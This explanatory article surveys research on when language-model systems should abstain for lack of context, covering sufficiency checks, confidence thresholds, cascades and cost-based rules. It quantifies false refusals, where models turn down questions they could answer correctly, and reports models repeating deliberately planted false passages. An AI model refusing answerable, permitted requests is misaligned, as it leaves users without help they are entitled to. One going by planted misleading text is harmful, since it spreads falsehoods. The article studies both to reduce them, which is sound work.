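# When language model systems should refuse a task for lack of context

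## What it means to refuse for lack of context

A large language model usually produces text even when it lacks the information a task requires. For example, a user may ask about a file that nobody attached, or a search may return pages on the right subject that lack the one fact needed. The model can then guess or decline to answer. Anyone who builds on such models has to decide when they should decline, which is harder when several models share the work.

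*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question based on web lore. According to the lore, the "Page Not Found" error code is named after room 404, which held a central database of error messages at a famous laboratory. The task is to name the laboratory. One passage places room 404 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so a reader can answer from it. Another passage explains that a 404 error means a web server cannot find a page, perhaps because someone mistyped the address or moved the page. This passage is highly relevant, but a reader cannot answer from it because it does not identify the laboratory.

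A model refuses, or abstains, when it declines to answer because the information it has is inadequate. Its context is everything it is given for a task, including the request, files, earlier messages and the results of any tools it has used. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages before it answers, and these are also part of the context. Context is sufficient when one can construct a plausible, definite answer to the request from it.

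The room 404 story is false. The *Room 404* page of Cernipedia, CERN's own wiki, calls it a popular myth. It says that programmers chose the number arbitrarily and that Robert Cailliau, who designed the Web with Tim Berners-Lee, has denied any link to a room. The passage about CERN still counts as sufficient, because a plausible answer follows from it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Google's example, deliberately allows for incorrect answers in the context, since a system in use has no answer key to check against. Context can therefore be sufficient but false, which causes much of the difficulty in deciding when a system should refuse.

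### How context falls short

The most obvious defect in a request is missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out.

Incomplete context is harder to spot because some of the necessary facts are there. Joren and colleagues note that a passage giving New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born, unless it also states that all her children were born there. The facts can also be at the wrong level of detail. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a city's average income when the context contains two people's salaries.

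Ambiguity can lie in the request or in the context. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) point out in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* that "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" has no single answer until someone adds a year. But an ambiguous request does not always make the context insufficient. Suppose a user asks what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because a system can answer for each Mia. If the question is which country Ali lives in, they count "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if another sentence says that Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille. Whether the problem is in the request or the context also affects the remedy, since another search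 may supply missing context, but usually only the user can say which film they meant.

Contradictory context offers more than one answer and no way to choose, as when one sentence puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another puts it at $12 million. Misleading context appears sufficient but supports a wrong answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) takes a passage that identifies Tami Lynn as the singer of a particular song and replaces her name with Anne Archer, and the passage reads as well as before. Setiawan points out that a system only has to check whether the context is sufficient to notice missing evidence, but to notice misleading evidence it has to check the facts for consistency, which requires something to compare them with.

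Sometimes a request rests on a false premise. In an example from Muhamed and colleagues, a user asks about a firm's "Mars division" when the context shows that the firm has none. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) give the example of a user asking whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. They allow either a refusal or a reply that corrects the mistake, which may also answer the corrected question. Room 404 is a harder case than either because the passage repeats the user's error.

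Some questions cannot be answered however much context a system collects, either because nobody knows the answer or because the user wants an opinion that the facts cannot supply, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful given only their dimensions. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a model that answers without sufficient knowledge as answering a different question from the one the user asked. For example, a model that gives a dog owner a dose in milligrams without knowing the dog's weight has answered for a dog whose weight it made up.

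### Abstention and safety refusal

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates three grounds for refusing: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Itai and colleagues give an example of each. The Casino Royale question is ambiguous. The model could not know who wrote "Starlight Reverie", because no such novel exists. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is potentially harmful, and declining it is a safety refusal.

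Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for all three, while Kirichenko and colleagues treat refusals for policy, safety or copyright reasons separately. The separation makes sense because a system that refuses for safety reasons may well be able to answer, while one that abstains for lack of context has no adequate basis for an answer. Adding "2006" to the film question removes the reason to abstain, but describing the lock more fully doesn't remove the reason to refuse.

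The survey also separates answerability from confidence. Answerability, which Wen and colleagues write as a(x), depends on the request and the material that comes with it. Confidence, c(x, y), concerns a particular answer y, so the system must draft an answer before it can estimate its confidence. The two don't always match. The room 404 question is unanswerable from the passage about typing mistakes and missing pages, yet a model whose training data included the myth might be very confident in "CERN".

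Refusal also comes in degrees. Kirichenko and colleagues count "I don't know", a request for clarification, a caveat and a partial answer all as abstention. Wen and colleagues also recognise partial abstention ("I can't answer, but I suppose..."), and they count a reply that refutes the question but not one that reframes it. Two studies can therefore classify the same reply differently, which makes their refusal rates hard to compare.

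### The possible results

Crossing the state of the context with what the system does gives six results.

| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient context** | The intended result | Bad answer: the model misused the context, or the context was misleading | False refusal, if the system could have answered correctly |
| **Insufficient context** | Right from memory, inference or luck | Bad answer: the model filled the gap with an invention | Proper refusal, unless the system could have been right anyway |

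Researchers usually call the wrong answers in the middle column hallucinations, though a model that faithfully repeats a misleading passage has not invented anything.

A false refusal is a refusal of a task that the system could have done correctly, so false refusals can occur in both rows. Joren and colleagues list ways in which a model can be right without sufficient context. A guess at a yes/no question has an even chance of being right. If the passages list the actresses in a film but not the television role that the user asked about, the model may remember the role from training. It may also correctly guess what an ambiguous question means. A system that refuses whenever context is insufficient would never give these correct answers.

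Not every refusal in the top row is false. A weak model may be unable to use a good passage, in which case refusing is the best it can do. Setiawan therefore counts false abstentions only among questions that the model answers correctly when given full supporting passages and an explicit option to abstain. The top row also includes misleading context, where refusal is desirable. Setiawan scores every answer given on misleading context as a failure, even a true one, because the aim is to test whether models detect unreliable context. A user who only wants the right singer would count a true answer as a success.

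### Coverage, accuracy and confidence

Suppose a system receives 100 requests, drafts an answer to each, and estimates the chance that each answer is correct. Designers can base this estimate, called the confidence, on the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, on the agreement between repeated samples, or on the model's own statement. In this example, 40 drafts have a confidence of 90%, another 40 have 80%, and the last 20 have 40%.

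Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. If the system in the example is perfectly calibrated, 36, 32 and 8 of the drafts in its three groups are right, for a total of 76.

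The designer sets a refusal threshold, the confidence below which the system refuses. Coverage is the share of requests the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 24 | 100% | 76% | 0 |
| 60% | 68 | 12 | 80% | 85% | 8 |
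| 85% | 36 | 4 | 40% | 90% | 40 |

Moving from no threshold to 60% prevents 12 wrong answers and loses 8 right ones. Going on to 85% prevents 8 more wrong answers and loses another 32 right ones. Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off using selective risk, the average loss on the requests that a system answers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy.

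Refusing helps in this way only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is separate from calibration. If the system had reported 99%, 95% and 90% for the same three groups, a threshold of 60% would stop none of the drafts, although their order would be unchanged. The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1.0 for perfect separation. In both versions of the example it is about 0.74.

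### Systems of several models

In a multi-model system, two or more models answer, check, vote or hand work to one another. The members of a panel answer in parallel, and a rule such as majority voting combines the results. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) explains that in a debate, the members also see each other's answers and reply over several rounds. A judge is a model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. Some systems, such as the LLM-Blender method described in *SWRouter* (2026), rank the candidates and then merge them into a new answer. A chain passes work along, for instance from an agent that searches to one that summarises to one that writes, so the writing agent may have no information about what the search failed to find. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes hybrids of these forms that repeatedly feed the answers of several models into one that consolidates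 them.

A cascade starts with a cheap model and calls a stronger one when needed. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) proposes a cascade in which every model except the last has two confidence thresholds. The model answers if its confidence is above the higher threshold and passes the request on if it is between the two. If its confidence is below the lower threshold, the whole cascade refuses. The last model can only answer or refuse. The reasoning is that models tend to fail on the same requests, so refusing early saves the cost of calling a stronger model that would probably fail too. However, the cheap model will sometimes refuse a request that the stronger one could have handled.

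Whether a system can refuse depends on its design. The judge's instructions in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) include the line "If all are wrong, pick the closest." A judge that follows it will return an answer even when every candidate is wrong.

It also matters whether all the members of a panel read the same passages or each holds only a part. Social psychologists have studied groups whose members hold different information since Stasser and Titus introduced the "hidden profile" in 1985, as *Consilience* (2026) recounts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines the hidden profile for AI agents as a condition in which no member can derive the correct decision from its own information, but the group can once it pools what it has. For example, three agents might be choosing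 a supplier, one with the prices, one with the delivery dates and one with the safety records. Each would be right to refuse on its own. But if the system counted those refusals and gave up, it would commit a false refusal, because the pooled context was sufficient.

### Four views

Researchers and designers have proposed four main rules for when a system should refuse. One is to check the context before answering and refuse if it is insufficient. Another is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a set level, regardless of where the answer came from. A third is to have several models decide together and refuse when they disagree or are uncertain about the same thing. The fourth is to refuse only after trying to ask the user, search again or state the assumptions on which an answer depends.

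## The view that a system should check the context before it answers

On this view, a system should check whether it has enough context before any model answers the request. If it doesn't, the system refuses or fetches more.

### The case for checking first

Search engines choose passages by relevance, but a relevant passage may not contain the answer. Suppose a user asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives Bong's birth year as 1969. If the search returns the first passage and one about the film's awards instead of the second, both passages are about the right film, but nobody can answer the question from them.

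Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use this example and explain why the search step gives no warning. A web cache reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. A semantic search, which ranks passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, always returns the top few, even when nothing in its index contains the answer. Rashtchian and Juan therefore call relevance alone "the wrong thing to measure".

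The answering model often fails to detect that its context is insufficient. Chen and colleagues gave twelve open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, 600 questions with passages and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. Half of the questions had insufficient passages, and the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient passages.

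A separate check has two practical advantages. It doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because whether the passages contain an answer depends only on the question and the passages. It can also run outside the answering model, so designers can use the same check for several models, or replace a model without training the new one to refuse.

Chen and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse doesn't teach it to check the context. The training rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, so the model learns which questions it can answer, regardless of the passages it is given. They illustrate this with NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events that no model could have memorised. Four methods that judged a drafted answer ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance. A check that read only the question and the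 passages did so 77.3% of the time.

### What counts as sufficient

Most of this work uses a definition from Joren and colleagues. They write a request as a pair (Q, C), where Q is the question and C is the context. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer A′ could plausibly answer Q, given what C contains. "Plausibly" here means that the answer is of the right kind, so if the question is about a birthplace, A′ has to be a place.

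Sufficiency differs from entailment, which fact-checking tools usually test. An entailment test takes a particular answer and checks whether the context supports it. Context that entails the correct answer is sufficient, but context can also be sufficient without entailing it. This happens when the answer key concerns one person and the passage describes another with the same name, or when the passage is false, as in the room 404 story.

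Joren and colleagues add rules for harder cases. For multi-step questions, a reader may combine several facts but must not supply a missing link. If the question or the context is ambiguous, the context must make clear which answer goes with which reading.

The rule on ambiguity is lenient, so a check that follows it would let the question about Mia through. The answering model would still have to give both answers or ask for clarification.

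### How well a model can apply the definition

Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater, a language model that reads a question and its context and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. They prompt the model to list and answer the smaller questions involved, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, before it gives the label. The prompt also includes a worked example about the year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passage identifies the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives its years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

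The researchers tested the rater on 115 cases that they had labelled by hand. They made the cases deliberately difficult, often by including passages that mention the right names but lack the answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label in 93% of cases with the worked example and in 87% without it. FLAMe, a smaller Google model for rating text, reached 87.8%. Two methods that had access to the correct answer did worse. An entailment model scored 82.6%, mainly because it missed 27% of the sufficient contexts, and a simple search for the words of the correct answer scored 80.9%.

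A score of 93% on 115 cases means eight mistakes, so a few more hard cases could move the figure by several points. Tests of this kind can also be easier than they look. Chen and colleagues found that on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage distinguishes answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. Word counting succeeded only 57.3% of the time when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

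Chen and colleagues therefore compare matched pairs, each with a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example. They make the insufficient version by replacing a passage, deleting one or changing the question. The score is the share of pairs in which the rater ranks the sufficient version higher, with ties counting as half. For a rater that outputs only yes or no, this equals the average of its accuracy on sufficient context and its accuracy on insufficient context, so it is roughly comparable with the 93%. The prompt from Joren and colleagues scored 78.4% across six datasets with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 54.0%, close to chance.

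Their method, RINSE, adds up three scores. The first measures whether each part of the question has matching text in the passages, the second measures whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and the third comes from the internal state of a small language model that has processed the passages together. RINSE averaged 83.7% and took 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. The comparison slightly favours RINSE because it produces a graded score, while GPT-6 Luna's yes-or-no labels tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna still did better on SQuAD 2.0, scoring 79.9% to RINSE's 68.4%.

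A check that ranks passages well may still be poor at deciding which requests to block. When Chen and colleagues added RINSE as a check before their twelve models, the average rate of answering fell from 63.6% to 51.1% on insufficient passages and from 86.1% to 78.3% on sufficient ones. For every 100 requests of each kind, RINSE stopped about 12 unsupported answers and about 8 supported ones, though some of those 8 may have been wrong anyway. The models still answered about half of the requests they should have refused.

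A designer can choose which mistakes a check makes more often. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a trained judge for a system that searches repeatedly. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the judge marked 6.44% of the insufficient contexts as sufficient and 31.60% of the sufficient contexts as insufficient. If the system responds to the second kind of mistake by searching again, the mistake adds one more search. If the system refused instead, it would turn away nearly a third of the requests for which it had enough context.

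### How passages affect refusals

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to study how models behave when their context is insufficient. The main comparison covered Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B. All four date from May to August 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

Insufficient context was common even in standard tests. The rater found it in 55.4% of the examples from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take two to four linked steps to answer, and in 22.6% of those from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time and comes with hand-picked sources.

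The models abstained less often when they were given passages. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. Passages are fetched to turn refusals into answers, so a lower rate is not in itself a problem, but many of the refusals became wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions with no context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that having any context at all makes a model more confident.

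However, the two Gemma figures cover different sets of questions. In the charts Joren and colleagues use for this comparison, the results without context cover the whole dataset, while those for insufficient context cover only the questions whose passages lacked the information needed to answer them. Those questions may be harder, so the passages may not account for the entire rise.

Results on the 115 cases with human labels are unaffected by the rater's errors. When the context was insufficient, the models tested abstained on 50% to 73% of questions and answered wrongly on 15% to 40%. When it was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers 14.3% of the time and Gemma 25.4%. Even a perfect check would not have prevented those errors, because the context already contained the information needed to answer.

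### What a plain gate would discard

The simplest design is a gate that refuses whenever the rater's label is "insufficient". The main objection comes from Joren and colleagues themselves, who found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. In slides for their conference talk, they warn that such a gate would make a system answer "I don't know" too often.

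The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. A plain gate would therefore have discarded about 34 right answers per 100 questions in the dataset and prevented at most 21 wrong ones. Gemma answered only 10.1% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, so the gate would have discarded about 6 right answers and prevented up to 50 wrong ones.

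Joren and colleagues think that memory explains most of the correct answers. GPT-4o could answer 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions without any passages. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) found that GPT-4o could answer from memory more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset. Memory does not explain every correct answer, because Joren and colleagues still found some after they removed the questions that a model could answer without passages. An insufficient passage can supply a fact that the model lacked, or show which meaning of an ambiguous question is more likely.

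Some critics therefore blame the yes-or-no label. *CLADE* (2026) points out that it groups passages that narrow down the answer with useless ones. For example, a passage stating that a writer was born in France does not identify the town, but it would support a less specific answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions with several parts, where a system should answer some parts and abstain on others, which a single label for the whole question cannot express.

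The objection is weaker where a model is unlikely to know the answer without the context. On the 115 cases with human labels, which the researchers chose because they depend on the context, models were right on only 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient context. Checking the context first would probably lose few good answers in a system that searches a company's private files, but it might lose many in a general knowledge service.

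The value of a right answer from memory also depends on the user. It is good enough for someone settling a trivia question, but it may not be for a lawyer who needs to know what a contract says, because nothing in the documents supports the answer and the lawyer cannot tell it apart from a guess. For the lawyer, a plain gate discards much less of value than the 35% to 62% suggests.

### Combining the label with confidence

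Joren and colleagues respond to the objection by treating the label as one piece of evidence among others. Their method, selective generation, works in four steps:

1. The answering model drafts an answer and estimates the chance that it is right. For open models such as Gemma, the system samples 20 answers and prompts the model five times to judge whether the answer is correct. Repeated sampling is expensive for Gemini and GPT, so the system instead asks each for its two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and keeps the likelier one.
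2. FLAMe labels the context. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the system splits the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words). If FLAMe finds any one chunk sufficient, the whole context counts as sufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the confidence and the label into one score that predicts whether the answer is wrong.
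4. The system answers if the score is good enough and refuses otherwise.

The regression can be written so that a higher score means a better chance of being right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁c + b₂s

Here c is the model's confidence, and s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not. The training data determine the three constants. If the designer sets the threshold at z = t, and b₁ is positive, the system answers when

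c ≥ (t − b₀ − b₂s) / b₁

When the context is insufficient, the system therefore requires its confidence to be higher by b₂/b₁. If b₁ were 4 and b₂ were 1, a system that required 60% confidence with sufficient context would require 85% without it. If b₂ were very large, the decision would depend only on whether the context was sufficient, and if b₂ were zero, it would depend only on confidence. The designer picks t to suit the application, and may base it on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

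In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Joren and colleagues report that when Gemini, GPT and Gemma used the method, the share of their answers that were correct was 2% to 10% higher than with confidence alone. The gain depended on the dataset and on how many questions the system answered. On HotpotQA, it was more than 10% for Gemma when the system answered only its safest questions, and more than 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions.

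The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues suggest that when most answers are wrong anyway, the model's confidence already captures most of what one can predict about its errors. The label may also be less useful because FLAMe judges each chunk of the context separately. If one chunk names the director of *Parasite* and another gives Bong's birth year, neither is sufficient alone, so FLAMe will wrongly label the whole context insufficient.

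The researchers also tried training the answering model itself to abstain. They trained Mistral 3 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". In one version they chose the 400 at random, and in another they chose questions with insufficient context. Both versions made the model less cautious. On MuSiQue, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less, while its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The experiment used one small model, and the results varied a lot between stages of training, but they give some support to keeping the decision to abstain outside the answering model.

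### Asking what is missing

Another way to improve the check is to have a model name the missing information before it judges whether the context is sufficient. Jain and Garimella argue that asking the model for a direct yes-or-no judgment works for questions about simple facts but often fails for questions that require inference, such as why peace negotiations broke down.

In Jain and Garimella's method, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first guesses five times what information is missing, because its guesses can change from one attempt to the next. In one example, the model was asked how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour and was given a passage saying that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one attempt, the model judged this insufficient because the passage did not separate tour income from other income, but in another it judged the passage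 sufficient. Jain and Garimella chose five attempts because the rate of disagreement levelled off after four.

The system then converts each guess into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the guess most similar on average to the others as the consensus on what is missing. If the guesses differ too much for a consensus, the system can treat the context as insufficient. Otherwise a stronger model, GPT-4o, searches the context for the supposedly missing information. The context is sufficient if GPT-4o finds that information and insufficient if it doesn't, in which case the system can tell the user or a search tool what is missing.

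Jain and Garimella compared this with the rater from Joren and colleagues, also running on GPT-4o, after removing questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory.

| Dataset | Joren rater | Gap method | Gap method with strict checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% | Not reported |
| MuSiQue, with unanswerable questions | 59.5% | 72.1% | Not reported |
| Questions about BBC articles | 63.9% | 78.8% | Not reported |
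| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The gap method did much better on long chains of facts and on questions that require inference. It did worse on SQuAD 2.0 and on FaithEval, a test of whether models stick to their context, because GPT-4o accepted reasonable inferences where these tests require an explicit statement. When Jain and Garimella changed the instructions to reject inferences, the method scored higher than the rater on both. The FaithEval result needs some caution because they used only its unanswerable questions, so a check that called every context insufficient would have scored 100%.

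They conclude that sufficiency is a matter of degree and that designers should set the strictness to suit the task. One of their examples shows the danger of leniency. A user asked who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, and the passage listed the companies that run the trains. The test's designers had removed a sentence that described the lines as government-owned. GPT-4o inferred that the operators owned the lines and accepted the passage as sufficient.

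*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) applies a similar idea to what a model remembers. In Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the model lists the facts it needs to answer a question and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. If the average reaches a threshold, the model answers using the facts it has accepted. Otherwise it refuses. The average can reach the threshold even when confidence in an essential fact is low. For example, nine facts at 1.0 and one at 0.1 average 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.90. Şenol therefore also tested a version that sets a minimum for every critical fact, but its results were similar.

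The main test used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. The questions came without passages, so the test measures how well the models judge their own knowledge, not whether they can assess a document. With a threshold of 0.90, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. But about 69% of the refusals were on questions that the same model answered correctly when it had to answer. Per 100 questions, the method prevented about 4 wrong answers but also lost about 8 right ones.

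The tradeoff was much better on a harder set of 300 questions that required short written answers. Five models gave wrong answers 41.2% of the time without the method and 27.4% with it. That is about 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and about 3 fewer right ones. The method requires at least three prompts per question instead of one, and it relies on confidence reported by the same model that may be mistaken.

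### Context that is sufficient but wrong

All these checks are vulnerable to misleading context, because a false passage that answers the question still counts as sufficient.

In August 2026, Setiawan tested how much this matters with GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that puts the same questions to a model under four conditions, each with five passages. In the supportive condition, all five passages contain the answer, with repeats where necessary. The degraded condition replaces two of them with relevant passages that lack the answer. In the missing condition, all five lack it. In the misleading condition, four lack it and the fifth is edited to support a wrong answer, like the passage that credits Anne Archer with Tami Lynn's song.

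The test used 1,000 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, which consists mostly of simpler factual questions. Setiawan could make a clean misleading edit for 532 of the 1,000. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) each ran under five policies. The first three policies were prompts to answer from the context, to abstain if the context was insufficient, or to reason about whether it was sufficient before deciding whether to answer.

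When explicitly instructed to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the questions if the evidence was missing. If the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct. Having the models reason first lowered the average answer rate only to 37.8%. However, the prompts told the models to use only the context provided, so a model that repeated the planted falsehood was following its instructions.

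Setiawan's models refused almost every question when the evidence was missing, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose models answered at least 40% of the questions with insufficient passages. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer, while Chen and colleagues often removed only one link in the chain of evidence. Setiawan also made the models fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", which may have prompted them to consider refusing.

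The two remaining policies try to catch false passages by comparing them with the model's memory. Both first run the model with the passages and the explicit instruction to abstain, then run it again without the passages. If the model abstains the second time or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the first answer. Otherwise, it applies the policy's check. The conflict check compares the wording of the two answers and refuses if they differ too much. The inference check uses a separate model, trained to recognise contradictions, and refuses if any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

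| Policy | Answered with misleading context | False refusals, supportive context | False refusals, degraded context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstain if insufficient | 41.6% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Reason, then decide | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Inference check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

The 0.0% is true by definition because Setiawan counts false refusals only among questions that a model got right under that policy. Both checks cut answers on misleading context by about two thirds. But the conflict check also refused half of the questions that the model could answer correctly from good passages, and the inference check refused almost a third.

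The loss is so large because these models can answer few of the questions from memory. Without passages, they answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly, so when the answer from memory and the passage disagree, the answer from memory is often wrong. On HotpotQA, Phi abstained on 95% of questions without passages, so the checks had almost nothing to compare. The inference check also fails when the model's answer from memory is the same wrong answer that the passage contains.

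Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not for deployment, and suggests that a second, independent search might provide a better comparison than memory. Setiawan did not test larger models. Their memory covers more facts and so should be more reliable, but Setiawan cites earlier work in which frontier models readily followed a coherent false passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

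## The view that a system should answer only above a set chance of being right

Joren and colleagues use the context label to adjust how confident a system must be before it answers. On another view, whether a system should answer depends entirely on its chance of being right, and sufficient context matters only because it usually raises that chance.

### The case for a threshold

A user who acts on an answer gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, whether it came from a passage, from the model's training or from inference. A check on the context covers only one of these sources, so it can block right answers that come from training and let false passages through. An estimate of the chance of being right can use all the evidence, including how reliable a passage looks and what the model learned in training. If a model has learned that the room 404 story is a myth, its confidence in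 "CERN" should fall even though the context is sufficient.

A threshold can also depend on the stakes. Context that is sufficient to answer a question in a quiz is also sufficient to answer it in a pharmacy, but a designer might require 50% confidence in the quiz and 99% in the pharmacy.

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces this view to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Chow assigned a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty, c, to a rejection. The best rule is then to reject whenever the most likely label has a probability below 1 − c. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory of selective classification, in which a classifier produces an answer and a selector decides whether to give it. Among other cases, they studied how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong.

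### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, a wrong answer costs L and a refusal costs r. If the drafted answer has a chance p of being right, answering is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth −r. Answering is better when

pV − (1 − p)L > −r

which rearranges to

p > (L − r) / (V + L)

If V = 1, L = 3 and r = 0, the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75, because it takes three right answers to make up for one wrong one. If a refusal carries a loss of 0.4, perhaps because the user has to search for the answer by hand, the threshold drops to 2.6/4, or 0.65. If a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, the system should always answer.

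The right threshold for a model depends on what happens after it refuses. In a multi-model system, a refusal can have value because another model may take over. Suppose a cheap model can pass requests to a stronger one that always answers, is right 80% of the time, and costs 0.05 to call. Passing the request on is worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) − 0.05 = 0.15, so r is −0.15 and the cheap model's threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.79.

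In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) build the same rule into the scoring of tests. A right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Here V is 1, r is 0 and L is t/(1 − t), so V + L is 1/(1 − t) and L/(V + L) is t. A model therefore gains by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. They also describe an equivalent version that gives t points for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer.

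| Scoring rule | Right | Refusal | Wrong | Answer when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty for errors, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Penalty for errors, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for refusals | 1 | t | 0 | t |
| Chow's costs | 0 | −c | −1 | 1 − c |

On a yes/no question, the better guess always has at least an even chance of being right, so a threshold below 0.5 never leads to a refusal. Jiang proves a similar result for models that must learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. Up to a threshold of 0.5, the option to refuse doesn't help in the worst case. At a higher threshold t, it can cut the expected shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), which is 2 at a threshold of 0.75 and 5 at 0.9. For some kinds of problem the benefit stays small however heavy the penalty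 for a wrong answer, because the examples don't show the model which questions it will get wrong. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers and examples without labelling errors.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

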